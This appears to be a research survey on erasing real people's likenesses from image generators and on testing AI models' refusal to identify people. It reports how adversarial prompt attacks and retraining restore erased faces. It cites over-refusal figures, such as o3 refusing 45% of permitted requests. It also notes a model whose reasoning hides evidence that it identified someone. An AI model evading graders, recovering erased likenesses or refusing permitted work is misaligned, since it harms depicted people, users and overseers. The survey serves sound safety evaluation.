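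W = (Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division.

In a small invented example, each embedding has two numbers and the table has one row, so the layer gives one number per embedding. "Anna Berg", the name to erase, has the embedding (2, 1), and the neutral phrase "a person" has (0, 1). "Anna Bell", whom the developer wants to preserve, has (1, 2). The old table is (3, 1), so the layer gives 7 for Anna Berg, 1 for "a person" and 5 for Anna Bell. The new table should give 1 for Anna Berg, the same as for "a person", and still give 5 for Anna Bell.

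The first bracket is 1 · (2, 1) + 5 · (1, 2) = (7, 11). The second is a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying the first bracket by the inverse of the second gives the new table, (−1, 3). The new table produces −1 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 1 for Anna Berg and −1 · 1 + 3 · 2 = 5 for Anna Bell, as intended.

But suppose there is also an "Anna Bird", with the embedding (1, 1), whom the developer didn't think to list. Her result changes from 4 to 2, so the generator will treat her name differently even though nobody asked for that. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, which makes names easier to separate, but the developer still has to decide whom to preserve. Someone with exactly the same name as the erased person can't be on the preserve list, because both people have the same embedding.

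The edit takes less than a minute. The researchers tested how many artists they could erase from a set of 1,000 while preserving the rest. The original model scored 31.3 on a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts. The score fell to 30.1 with 100 artists erased and to 21.1 with 500 erased, at which point the pictures were also much worse in general. If erasing people works like erasing artists, a company could remove a short list of celebrities but not everyone who asked.

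Later methods extend the idea but still rely mostly on names. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a successor called MACE, which can erase up to 100 concepts but requires training a small add-on for each. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam and Adjeroh, November 2026) tests a method on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. The method changes the text encoder's internal numbers each time someone enters a prompt, without changing the generator's weights, and is meant to leave related people undisturbed.

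### Why erasing a name does not erase a face

A pupil can generate a picture of a classmate without typing her name. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) explains how DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, makes this possible. The user fine-tunes the generator on three to five photographs and links the new face to a rare string of letters such as "sks". The prompt is then "a sks person", so an edit that redirects the classmate's name does not affect it. The pupil can also do this after the developer has erased the classmate, which adds her face to the edited model.

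Erasing a classmate's name from an image generator would probably remove little information about her. If the generator hasn't learned what she looks like, it produces a made-up face for her name, and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) would train it to avoid that face rather than her real one.

A generator can keep the ability to draw something it knows well even after the link from the word is removed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept from methods that destroy the ability to produce it. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased everyday objects such as airplanes. The erasure methods ESD and UCE worked fairly well against ordinary prompts, but the objects could return in more than 90% of pictures when the researchers supplied them through inputs derived from images.

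A private person therefore needs a method that acts on the face. *SUGAR* (2025) credits GUIDE, an earlier method, as the first to remove an identity from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Two methods from 2026 do something similar for diffusion models that take a face as input. One changes how the generator responds to a face embedding, and the other changes the network that processes the user's photograph.

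### PIU sends one face to another

Cancino Estrada and colleagues built Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning (PIU) for Arc2Face, whose prompt is fixed apart from the face embedding, so there is no name to edit. They also tried UCE on five people, with face embeddings in place of names, but in all 240 runs a recognition network still matched every picture to the person they had tried to erase.

ESD doesn't transfer directly either. It pushes towards what the generator would draw without a name, but Arc2Face without a particular identity still draws a generic face, and steering towards that made the pictures less realistic. PIU steers towards a specific other person instead, called the anchor. The target for the noise prediction is

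ε_old(z_t, t, a) − η · [ε_old(z_t, t, f) − ε_old(z_t, t, a)]

where f is the embedding of the person to forget and a is the anchor's, after the text encoder has processed them. This is ESD's formula with the anchor in place of the missing prompt. With η = 0, the generator simply learns to respond to the person's embedding as it would to the anchor's. A higher η also pushes it away from the person's original face.

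A second part of the training loss preserves how the model generates everyone else. At each step, the researchers give the model embeddings of other people and penalise any difference between its predictions and the frozen copy's. They give this part ten times the weight of the first. When they left it out, other people's faces changed badly and drifted towards the anchor.

During this training, the researchers give the model embeddings of the person's photographs instead of the photographs themselves, and start the generator from random noise. They do this to change its response to the face rather than to particular pictures. They also blend the embeddings in random proportions, so that the model learns to redirect a range of similar embeddings, because a new photograph will have a slightly different embedding from the old ones. Training changes only 4.3% of the weights, in the cross-attention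 layers that distinguish most clearly between people.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 50 people from a collection of celebrity photographs that Arc2Face had been trained on, with an average of 15 photographs per person. They used about two thirds of each person's photographs for erasure and kept the rest for testing. They erased one person at a time, starting from the original model each time.

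The table compares PIU with UCE and two other methods the researchers adapted to Arc2Face. SISS is meant to remove the influence of particular training pictures, and WID also sends one identity to another but does nothing to protect other people. The similarity columns give average ArcFace scores between generated faces and the real person. The combined score is the share of other people's pictures that the recogniser still matched correctly, divided by the sum of 0.01 and the share of the erased person's pictures that it still matched to that person. A score of about 1 means nothing was erased, and the maximum is 100.

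| Method | Similarity, erased person | Similarity, other people | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 89 |

PIU clearly did best, and a second recognition network gave nearly the same results. Much of the improvement came from the push away from the original face. In a smaller test on ten people, matching the anchor alone (η = 0) left an average similarity of 0.56 and a combined score of 1.6. With η = 1, the similarity fell to 0.34 and the score rose to 82. Raising η to 3 reduced the similarity to 0.19, but the pictures generated from the erased person's embedding became noticeably worse.

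An average of 0.31 isn't very reassuring, though, because the combined score counts a picture as erased once the recogniser finds someone else who matches it better, even if it still resembles the original person quite closely. People at the classmate's school will judge a picture by whether it looks like her, even if one of thousands of celebrities would be a closer match.

### How similar should the anchor be?

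Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose an anchor whose ArcFace similarity to the person was about 0.2. If the anchor is too similar, the two predictions barely differ and the model has little to learn. If it is too different, the generator has to change its predictions a lot, which may distort the faces. In tests on 20 people, an anchor at 0.1 erased more than one at 0.2, but the researchers preferred 0.2 because it produced better pictures.

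In *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, Tok (2026) examined this choice on the same generator with a simpler method. Tok left Arc2Face's weights unchanged and trained a small adapter that alters a face embedding before it reaches the generator. The adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters and needs three photographs of the person. Tok tested redirecting each person to one of their three nearest neighbours, using the 30 people with the closest lookalikes in a collection of 5,956 celebrities.

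| Neighbour chosen | Average similarity to the person | Pictures still matched to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.87 | 51.9% |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.8% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.6% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0% |

Tok counted a match only if the person was the closest of seven people and the similarity was above about 0.15, a threshold that 1% of pairs of different people reached. PIU's average similarity of 0.31 is higher. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reference photographs, but it suggests that many of PIU's pictures might still match the person in a direct check.

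Some of the failures in Tok's first row may have occurred because the collection lists some celebrities twice. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that a similarity above 0.6 between two photographs almost always meant they showed the same person, so an average of 0.87 between supposedly different people is suspicious. Mapping a person to their own duplicate entry would erase nothing. The improvement from the middle neighbour to the least similar one is smaller but probably more relevant to ordinary cases.

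Tok also tried to reproduce PIU from its published description but could not get a usable balance between forgetting one person and keeping the others. Tok says the cause may be an error in the reproduction or details missing from the description. Cancino Estrada and colleagues have since made their code public, so others can check.

Anchors also raise an ethical problem, because in both studies the anchor is another real person. When Tok used the least similar neighbour, 710 of 720 pictures matched that neighbour. If the pupil uploaded the classmate's photograph to such a system and asked for a cruel picture, the system could produce one of an uninvolved stranger. An operator should use an invented face or the face of someone who has agreed to it.

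### IREU changes the network that reads the photograph

Many portrait generators take an ordinary photograph and a written prompt, such as "a person reading in a garden". An image encoder first turns the photograph into an embedding, which determines whose face the generator draws. *IREU*, short for Identity-Related Encoder-Only Unlearning (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), changes only this encoder, not the generator.

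The operator needs one photograph of the person. Face-swapping software puts someone else's face into the photograph and keeps the rest of the scene the same. The encoder then turns both versions into embeddings, and subtracting the second from the first shows which numbers depend on whose face it is. The operator selects the 40% with the largest differences and sets a new target for the person's embedding:

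z_target = z + α · (M ⊙ Δz)

Here z is the embedding of the original photograph, Δz is the difference between the two versions, and M ⊙ keeps the selected 40% of the differences and sets the rest to zero. The researchers set α to 100.

Suppose an embedding has only five numbers, and the original photograph gives (0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0) while the swapped one gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.2, 0, 0.1, −0.3, 0), where the first and fourth numbers are the largest in magnitude. Multiplying those two by 100 and adding them to the original embedding gives the target, (20.3, −0.1, 0.5, −29.8, 0). Its first and fourth numbers are now far outside their normal range, and the others haven't changed.

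Δz points from the swapped face towards the original, so adding it moves the target further from the swapped face. IREU therefore doesn't turn the person into the one whose face was used in the swap. The operator trains the encoder to map the person's photograph to the target, and to keep its old embeddings for photographs of other people.

The researchers tested this on a generator called FastComposer, erasing one person or five at once. They compared it with BIA, an earlier method that changes the generator, and with a simple version of their own method that pushes the whole embedding away from its old value. The similarity scores aren't comparable with PIU's because they come from a different recognition network. For the column on human judgements, 54 participants judged whether pictures made before and after erasure showed the same person.

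| People erased | Method | Similarity, photograph used | Similarity, new photographs | Judged the same person | Similarity, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | BIA | 0.05 | 0.18 | 27.9% | 0.55 |
| One | Whole embedding | 0.03 | 0.16 | 8.3% | 0.14 |
| One | IREU | 0.01 | 0.15 | 7.0% | 0.55 |
| Five | BIA | 0.15 | 0.32 | 59.0% | 0.52 |
| Five | Whole embedding | 0.02 | 0.19 | 11.8% | 0.01 |
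| Five | IREU | 0.02 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 0.53 |

Pushing the whole embedding erased the chosen people but ruined the generator for everybody else, especially when erasing five people. IREU avoided this damage. The column on new photographs matters most for the classmate, because the pupil is unlikely to upload the exact picture the classmate gave the operator. IREU's similarity on new photographs was 0.15, higher than the 0.01 for the photograph used in training but still far below the level for people it hadn't erased.

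An altered encoder can also work in other generators that use the same encoder. When the researchers put theirs into PhotoMaker without further training, pictures of the erased people from before and after the change had an average similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.84 for other people. A company with several products built on one encoder could therefore handle a request once for all of them. The alteration won't carry over to a generator that reads faces differently, such as Arc2Face, or stop DreamBooth, which learns a face by training on photographs of the person.

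IREU may also leave identifying details that a face recogniser can't measure. A face swap keeps the hair, clothes and surroundings, so the numbers that mainly encode these features are less likely to be among the selected 40%. Someone who sits behind the classmate every day might recognise her from her hair and favourite jacket. As far as the researchers describe, the study's participants had no such familiarity.

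### What does the person have to provide?

The methods differ a lot in what they require from the person who wants protection.

| Method | Needed from the person | What the operator changes | Reported effort for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | A name | Part of the generator | 1,000 training steps |
| UCE | A name | Two tables in each cross-attention layer | Under a minute |
| PIU | About 10 photographs | 4.3% of the generator's weights | 400 training steps |
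| Tok's adapter | Three photographs | An add-on before the generator | 1,000 training steps |
| IREU | One photograph | The image encoder | 1,000 training steps |

These are small jobs for a company. Shi and colleagues ran IREU on a single consumer graphics card. The company also needs photographs of other people to check that the model can still depict them, but the studies used public collections for this.

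The process is more awkward for the classmate, who has to know which generators might be used against her, contact each company and send it at least one clear photograph. The company has to confirm that the face is hers, because otherwise a stranger could have anyone erased. The company should delete the photographs afterwards, although it may need them again when it releases a new model.

If erasure succeeded, it would block harmless pictures of her as well as cruel ones. She couldn't use that generator to make a work headshot, and her parents couldn't use it to put her in a birthday card. Someone with a stalker may gladly accept this, but most people would be better off with a content rule that stops degrading pictures and allows the rest.

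Only whoever controls the model can erase a person from it. Shi and colleagues argue that European data-protection law puts this duty on the company that runs the service, though regulators have disagreed about how far the right to deletion applies to a model's weights. Users can't remove the altered part if the model runs on the company's own servers. If they can download the model, they can replace Tok's adapter and IREU's encoder, which are separate components, with the originals if they have them. ESD, UCE and PIU change the generator itself, so a user would need an older copy of it, which is easy to find for a popular model.

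Without any company's help, the classmate can still alter her photographs before posting them, to stop a generator from learning her face. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) report in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* that existing methods take between several seconds and tens of minutes per picture. They trained a network that alters new pictures without repeating that work, which makes protecting a whole album more practical. As with the alterations designed for vision-language models, the main weakness is that people can still use any unprotected picture of her.

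## How often does erasure fail?

Erasing a person from an image generator can fail in four ways. The person may still appear in response to ordinary prompts. They may return only when someone deliberately tries to bring them back. Erasure may spoil the generator's pictures of other people. And the model may do well on a test even though the developer hasn't actually removed the person. Methods that avoid one of these failures often suffer from another, so a single success rate isn't enough to judge a method by.

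*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured all four on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. The researchers' own method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), retrains only the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers, until prompts that name the person give nearly the same numbers as prompts that don't. They compared it with six other methods, erasing one celebrity (Melania Trump), then five, then ten. Each time, they generated 250 pictures from prompts naming the erased people and 2,500 from prompts naming 100 other celebrities. They then used Giphy's celebrity-recognition software to identify the person in each picture.

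### Ordinary prompts

After erasure with TEA, the software recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of pictures, whether the researchers had erased one person or ten. GLoCE, an earlier method, adds a small module for each erased person that acts only when that person comes up. With GLoCE, the software still recognised the erased people in 5.2% of pictures (13 of 250), with either five or ten people erased.

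The best recent methods therefore rarely fail in these tests, but the prompts were very simple. *UnHype* (2026), which follows the same earlier benchmark, gives examples such as "a photo of" the person or the person "in an official photo". People who want a picture of someone usually describe a scene as well.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tested more varied prompts. They erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and generated 2,000 pictures from prompts at eight levels of complexity. The simplest prompt was just a name, and one of the most elaborate described the celebrity jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt. A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference picture of the celebrity and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to 0–100.

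They tested UCE and four other existing methods (ESD, AP, AGE and ACE) that retrain the generator's noise predictions. They also tested a modified version of each that erases the name in many everyday contexts without erasing the contexts themselves. When the prompt was only the name, ESD, AP and AGE did better than their modified versions, but they did much worse when it included other words. A developer who trains a model to forget "Henry Cavill" and then tests it only on that name will overestimate how well the erasure works.

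The table gives average resemblance scores, which should be low for the erased people and high for 15 other celebrities the researchers wanted to keep.

| Method | Erased people, original method | Erased people, modified | Other people, original method | Other people, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
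| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

These numbers are average ratings, not failure rates. An average of 12 could mean that the celebrity is unmistakable in 12% of the pictures and absent from the rest, or that about half the pictures got 1 out of 4, the rating for someone who is almost certainly not the same person. So ESD's 11.8 doesn't show that ESD fails twelve times as often as TEA. The modified AGE has the same score in both columns, to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, because another measure of how well it kept other people improved a lot.

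With ordinary prompts, erasure fails more often on fast generators, which finish a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 to 100. Many erasure methods rely on correcting the picture gradually over many steps, but a fast generator determines its picture almost immediately. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to erase Angelina Jolie from fast versions of two releases of DreamShaper, a generator based on Stable Diffusion. They tested five methods, including their own (CePU), all of which train on pairs of wanted and unwanted pictures.

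On DreamShaper 8, Giphy's software did not recognise Jolie in any picture after any of the five erasure methods. On DreamShaper 7, it still recognised her in 11% to 34% of pictures, compared with 80% before erasure. The results differed this much between two releases of the same product, so a rate measured on one generator is poor evidence about another.

The samples were also small. The researchers made 64 pictures of Jolie per method, and even a perfect score on 64 pictures leaves room for failures. If a method fails in a share p of pictures, and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n pictures is

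(1 − p)^n

This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 4.6% with 64 pictures, or about 1.2% with the 250 pictures in the TEA tests.

### Deliberate pressure

In 2023, soon after ESD and UCE appeared, researchers recovered concepts that those methods seemed to have erased. Two of that year's attacks, UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell, are now standard tests. Farashah and colleagues used both on models from which they had erased ten celebrities. Both attacks alter only the prompt, but they assume that the attacker has a copy of the model.

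| Method | Pictures that brought the person back, UnlearnDiff | Pictures that brought the person back, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 16% |
| UCE | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | 38% | 14% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% |
| DES | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | 4% | 0.8% |

The older methods are still about as weak as the 2023 work suggested, but three newer ones resist the same attacks most of the time. All three alter the part of the model that processes the prompt. The differences among them are too small to rank them, because the UnlearnDiff column uses only 50 pictures per method. TEA's 4% is two pictures, and the 6% for the other two is three. With so few pictures, TEA's true rate could be as high as about 14%.

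After erasure with GLoCE, about one picture in 20 was still recognisable with ordinary prompts, and more than one in three under the UnlearnDiff attack. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on ordinary prompts alone to test erasure.

A method can also resist one attack and fail against another. Pham and colleagues tested their ten-celebrity models with a different attack, which adds noise. It raised the resemblance score from 13.6 to 39.6 for AP, from 18.8 to 33 for AGE and from 11.8 to about 28 for ESD. UCE scored only 2, lower than under ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiff brought people back in three quarters of UCE's pictures. The two studies erased different celebrities and scored them differently, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

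Training on varied contexts helped AP a lot under this pressure, lowering its score from 39.6 to 14.9, but hardly helped AGE, whose score fell from 33 to 30.

A pupil who uses a generator on a company's website doesn't have a copy of the model, so the 92% figure would overstate the risk there. Farashah and colleagues tested attackers without such access, but only on nudity, so they have no equivalent figures for people. Adversarial prompts succeeded 43% of the time against UCE, 33% against ESD and 1.1% against TEA.

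The celebrity tests used only the 2022 generator. The nudity tests also included a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5, on which TEA did noticeably worse. TEA cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 93% to 1.1% on the old generator, but only from 43% to 7.5% on the newer one. If erasing people follows the same pattern, TEA will work less well on current products than it did in the celebrity tests.

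### Damage to other people

Faces have much in common, and a generator uses mostly the same weights to draw them all. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), this is why removing one celebrity so easily affects others.

Erasing one person with TEA barely affected pictures of other people, but erasing ten did more damage. The software recognised the 100 other celebrities in 89.8% of pictures from the original generator, 89.7% after TEA erased one person and 82.6% after it erased ten. The drop from 89.8% to 82.6% is about 180 of the 2,500 pictures. A company that accepted requests from the public would have to erase far more than ten people.

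Other methods deteriorate much faster as more people are erased. When Pham and colleagues erased only Henry Cavill, the resemblance score for other celebrities was 80 with ESD and 84 with AP. When they erased ten people, it fell to 32 with ESD and 15 with AP. ACE scored in the seventies both times, but it left the ten erased people more recognisable than any other method did.

Patel and colleagues tested whether erasing Jolie also affected pictures of four other celebrities: Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal. They generated 64 pictures of each after erasing Jolie. The table shows how often Giphy's software recognised Jolie and the four others, for some of the methods. SAFREE adjusts each prompt as it comes in, and SafetyDPO, like CePU, trains on pairs of pictures.

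| Method | Jolie, DreamShaper 8 | Four others, DreamShaper 8 | Jolie, DreamShaper 7 | Four others, DreamShaper 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 68% | 80% | 69% |
| ESD, all layers | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 3% |
| ESD-x | 0% | 20% | 0% | 26% |
| UCE | 0% | 26% | 0% | 18% |
| SAFREE | 0% | 45% | 2% | 43% |
| SafetyDPO | 0% | 33% | 34% | 54% |
| CePU | 0% | 55% | 19% | 50% |

Every method in the table completely erased Jolie from DreamShaper 8. But when ESD retrained all the layers, the generator also lost nearly all its ability to draw the four other celebrities, whom the software recognised in just one of 256 pictures.

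The researchers didn't set any method to protect those four by name. A developer normally would protect a list of people, so the damage to well-known faces should be smaller in practice. The figures are a better guide to what happens to people the developer didn't think to list.

Erasing one person is most likely to damage depictions of people who resemble them or do the same job, so Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues measured the effect on these "neighbours". They erased eight celebrities one at a time and chose four neighbours for each, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama and Lionel Messi for Cristiano Ronaldo. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to compare faces from before and after each edit. The average similarity was 0.16 for the erased people and 0.76 for their neighbours, so the method changed the erased faces far more. Competing methods that changed the erased faces even more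 did 12 to 22 times as much damage to others.

The researchers point out that there is no standard test for this, and they picked the neighbours themselves. They also found that the internal features their method uses for Ronaldo and Messi overlap, so erasing one player could still affect the other.

Neighbours aren't always easy to guess, either. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports how far pictures of four other celebrities drifted when an earlier method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee. On a standard measure, the drift was 13.1 for Tom Cruise and 5.1 for Melania Trump. Few people would have guessed that Cruise was a neighbour of Lee. The paper's method, CARE, reduced the drift for Cruise to 5.9 and also reduced it for the other three.

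### Good scores without real removal

Giphy's software can't recognise anyone in a picture without a face. A method can therefore get a low recognition rate by making the generator draw a wall, a crowd seen from behind or a ruined image whenever someone types the erased name.

Farashah and colleagues warn that erasure can produce pictures with no detectable face, and they counted how often this happened. With ESD, 26% to 34% of the pictures of erased people had no detectable face. With AdvUnlearn, the share was 29% when one person was erased and 17% when five were, and with DES it was 25% when ten were. The share never exceeded 3.2% with TEA and stayed below 2% with UCE and GLoCE.

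A picture of a wall doesn't hurt the erased person, but it counts as a failure because it doesn't show that the generator can no longer produce the person's face. ESD produced the fewest faces of the seven methods, yet UnlearnDiff then brought people back in 92% of ESD's pictures.

Missing faces also lower the reported recognition rate. Suppose the software recognises the erased person in 20 of 250 pictures, and 80 of the 250 have no face. The reported rate is 8%, but among the 170 pictures that show a face it is about 12%.

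The usual overall score hides the problem completely. It combines e, the share of pictures in which the software recognises an erased person, with s, the share in which it recognises the others:

H = 2 · (1 − e) · s / ((1 − e) + s)

TEA scores about 0.90 with ten people erased. A generator that drew a brick wall whenever it was asked for an erased person, and drew everyone else as before, would score 0.95. GLoCE also scores slightly higher than TEA with five and ten people erased, because the formula doesn't account for what happens under attack.

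The face-similarity scores from Shivam and colleagues should also be read with care. The software found no face in 20.8% of the pictures of erased people, compared with 3.4% for their neighbours, and the average similarity of 0.16 leaves those pictures out. The researchers also compared the edited generator's pictures with the original generator's, not with photographs of the real celebrities. When the original generator made pictures of the same celebrity from different prompts, their similarity to each other ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the celebrity. For someone at the bottom of that range, a similarity of 0.16 after erasure doesn't show that the erasure worked.

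Detectors can also make erasure look worse than it is. When Farashah and colleagues tested nudity erasure on a third generator, FLUX.1-dev, one detector flagged 48% of the pictures made from Ring-A-Bell prompts and a second flagged 16%. The researchers looked at some of the pictures the first detector had flagged and found people wearing clothes. They scored the celebrity pictures only with Giphy's software, so nobody knows how much a second detector would change those rates.

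### Why celebrity results say little about private people

These researchers erased only famous people, largely because the software that scores the pictures recognises only celebrities. Some tests favour the best-known faces even more strongly. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the GLoCE researchers, who put two celebrities in each picture, kept only the prompts for which the software recognised both with at least 99% confidence.

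If a developer ran the same test on the classmate, she would get a perfect erasure score before anyone had changed the model. Neither the generator nor the software has learned her face, so the generator would invent one for her name and the software would fail to recognise her.

Better scoring would solve only part of this problem. ArcFace can compare any two faces, and the vision-language model that Pham and colleagues used can work from a reference picture of anybody. But a test of erasure also needs a generator that can draw the person, and generators that work from names can't draw most private people. The tests of PIU and IREU come closer to the classmate's situation, since those methods apply to generators that copy a supplied face, but Cancino Estrada and colleagues also tested PIU on celebrities.

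It is unclear whether tests on celebrities overstate or understate how often erasure fails for private individuals. An image generator whose training data includes a dozen pictures of a local shop owner may have learned only a faint likeness, which could be easier to remove than a film star's. But the developer would have less material for checking whether the erasure worked. Erasing the shop owner could also damage the model's depictions of different people, such as the owner's sister or someone with the same name in another town. A test that counts how many of 100 celebrities the model can still depict would not detect that damage.

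### Why a few photographs can restore a likeness

Erasure is meant to remove one person's face from an image generator while preserving its general ability to draw faces, which other users need. But a generator with that ability can usually learn a new face, and an erased person's face is no harder to learn than a stranger's. When a user personalises the generator with photographs of the erased person, the photographs supply the details that the developer removed. An erasure method that does less damage to the generator's ability to depict other people presumably also leaves it better at learning new faces.

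Personalisation restores a generator's ability to depict a celebrity whose name was erased. Erasing the classmate's name beforehand makes almost no difference, because the generator could not depict her until personalisation added that ability.

None of the failure rates above covers retraining. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change the model's weights, and leave resistance to such attacks for future work. TEA's 4% is therefore the failure rate against attackers who only type prompts.

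Retraining may undo an erasure by accident. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and colleagues in which erased concepts came back after further training on apparently unrelated data. A hobbyist who adapted an edited generator for another purpose might unintentionally restore its ability to depict an erased celebrity.

Pham and colleagues describe one response, called Meta-Unlearning, which simulates hostile retraining during erasure so that the model relearns the concept more slowly. It could be useful for a celebrity, because traces of the old likeness may remain in the model and speed up relearning. It would probably help the classmate much less, because the photographs contain everything a generator needs to reproduce her face.

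### Copies already released

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can replace the old version with the edited one for every user. But once a company has released the weights, it can only publish an edited version and hope people switch. Copies of the original remain on users' computers and other websites, where the company can't change or delete them. Someone who wants to depict an erased person has a reason to keep the original.

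Anyone has been able to download Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator in most of these experiments, since 2022. TEA's results on it therefore show what a developer could have achieved before releasing the model, or could still achieve on a hosted copy. They don't mean that the celebrities are harder to depict with copies people have already downloaded.

Adapted versions make erasure harder still. The Oxford researchers who studied Civitai collected more than 15,000 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. An edit to the original model doesn't carry over to versions that people have already made from it. Patel and colleagues warn that unwanted concepts can pass from a base model into its fast version and even become stronger there. Whoever publishes each version would have to erase the person again. Patel's method takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, but thousands of independent hobbyists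 would have to agree to do the work.

A user who downloads the edited version can also undo TEA by swapping the separate component it changes for the original, as with Tok's adapter and IREU's encoder. Shivam and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which they intend for companies that host a model. They say that it is "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism" for people who control the code.

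## How can the behaviour be verified?

An image generator that has had identities erased can score perfectly when tested on a classmate because it never learned her face. Tests of refusal can have the same flaw. If a tester shows a model 300 photographs of unknown people, asks who they are and gets no names, the model may have refused or may have been unable to recognise anyone. A sound test therefore needs to include some people the model can recognise. It also needs some harmless requests that the model should accept.

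### Whom to put in the test

Photos of public figures can test whether a model declines to name people it can recognise. Its training data probably includes thousands of pictures of a president, so a failure to recognise the face is an unlikely reason for not naming one. That refusal is correct under Anthropic's ban on naming anyone, but it is over-refusal under a rule that allows naming public figures.

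The test also needs volunteers who are private individuals, since the rule is meant to protect them, and they should differ in how much of their lives is online. A person with no public photographs, a shop assistant with an open Instagram account and someone who once appeared in the local paper face different risks. If the tester recruits only people with no public photographs, the results will make the model look safer than it is.

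The last group in the test set is invented people, with generated faces and made-up names. Any name the model gives for an invented face is wrong, so this group measures guessing. Testers need to count wrong names separately, because a score based on correct identifications does not penalise them. In its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported a test of publicly available facts about people. o3 was more accurate than the older o1 (59% against 47%) but also made things up more often (33% against 16%).

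### Matched requests

The tester should show the model pictures of a politician and a volunteer, in similar clothes and against the same background, and type the same question for each. This helps check that the model is reacting to the person and not the setting.

A pair of test prompts can also ask the same question but change whether the answer comes from the words or the speaker's voice. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' terms, quotes an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4o. If a random person on a recording says "four score and seven years ago", the model should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln. If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, the model should decline to identify the speaker. A model that refused both would be overcautious, and one that answered both would be recognising voices.

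Other pairs should change only the stated purpose. The tester uploads one volunteer's photograph twice, once with a story about returning a dropped scarf and once with no story. Neither request should produce a name. If the story gets the model to name the volunteer, users will soon learn to tell similar stories.

Testing depiction requires different pairs of requests, because a content rule applies mostly regardless of who is shown. The tester asks for a birthday caricature of a volunteer, then for a realistic picture of the same volunteer sobbing on a canteen floor, and repeats both requests with an invented face and a politician's. The generator should draw the caricature for all three faces and refuse the canteen picture of the volunteer, however politely the request is worded. If the policy makes an exception for satire of politicians or for invented faces, the tester has to write down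 the expected answers before starting.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A test should measure both over-refusal and wrongful compliance, which means granting a request that the policy forbids. A test that reports only one of these is easy to pass. For example, a model could pass a test of wrongful compliance by refusing every request.

OpenAI measured both when it tested how well three models controlled access to its image generator. The prompts, which testers had written to be difficult, covered many kinds of content.

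| Model that could refuse the request | Outcomes that weren't unsafe | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 86% |
| o3 | 98% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 64% |

OpenAI concluded that the models performed equally well. That is fair for the first column, but o3 refused 45% of the permitted requests and GPT-4o only 14%, a difference that someone trying to restore a grandparent's portrait would notice.

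For Sora 2, OpenAI went further and reported separate results for sexual content that used someone's likeness, covering both unsafe videos the filters missed and acceptable ones they blocked. The filters did slightly better on this content than on sexual content without a likeness, where they stopped 96.0% of unsafe videos and let through 96.2% of acceptable ones. This is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing a score for depicting real people, although it doesn't separate private individuals from famous ones.

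### Checking the reasoning and the tools

The tester should search the final answer, the visible reasoning and every tool call for the volunteer's name, and for details that would lead to it, such as an employer and a town. A grader who reads only the final answer will miss names that appear only in the reasoning, as two names did in the pilot with Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's tool calls matter even when its answer reveals nothing. If a model sends a woman's photograph to a face-search service and then declines to name her, the service has still received her picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that grade an agent's actions as well as its last message, but they cover harmful requests in general and don't single out identification.

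Visible reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence of whether a model has identified someone. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A name in the reasoning shows that the model has failed, but the model may still have identified the person even if no name appears.

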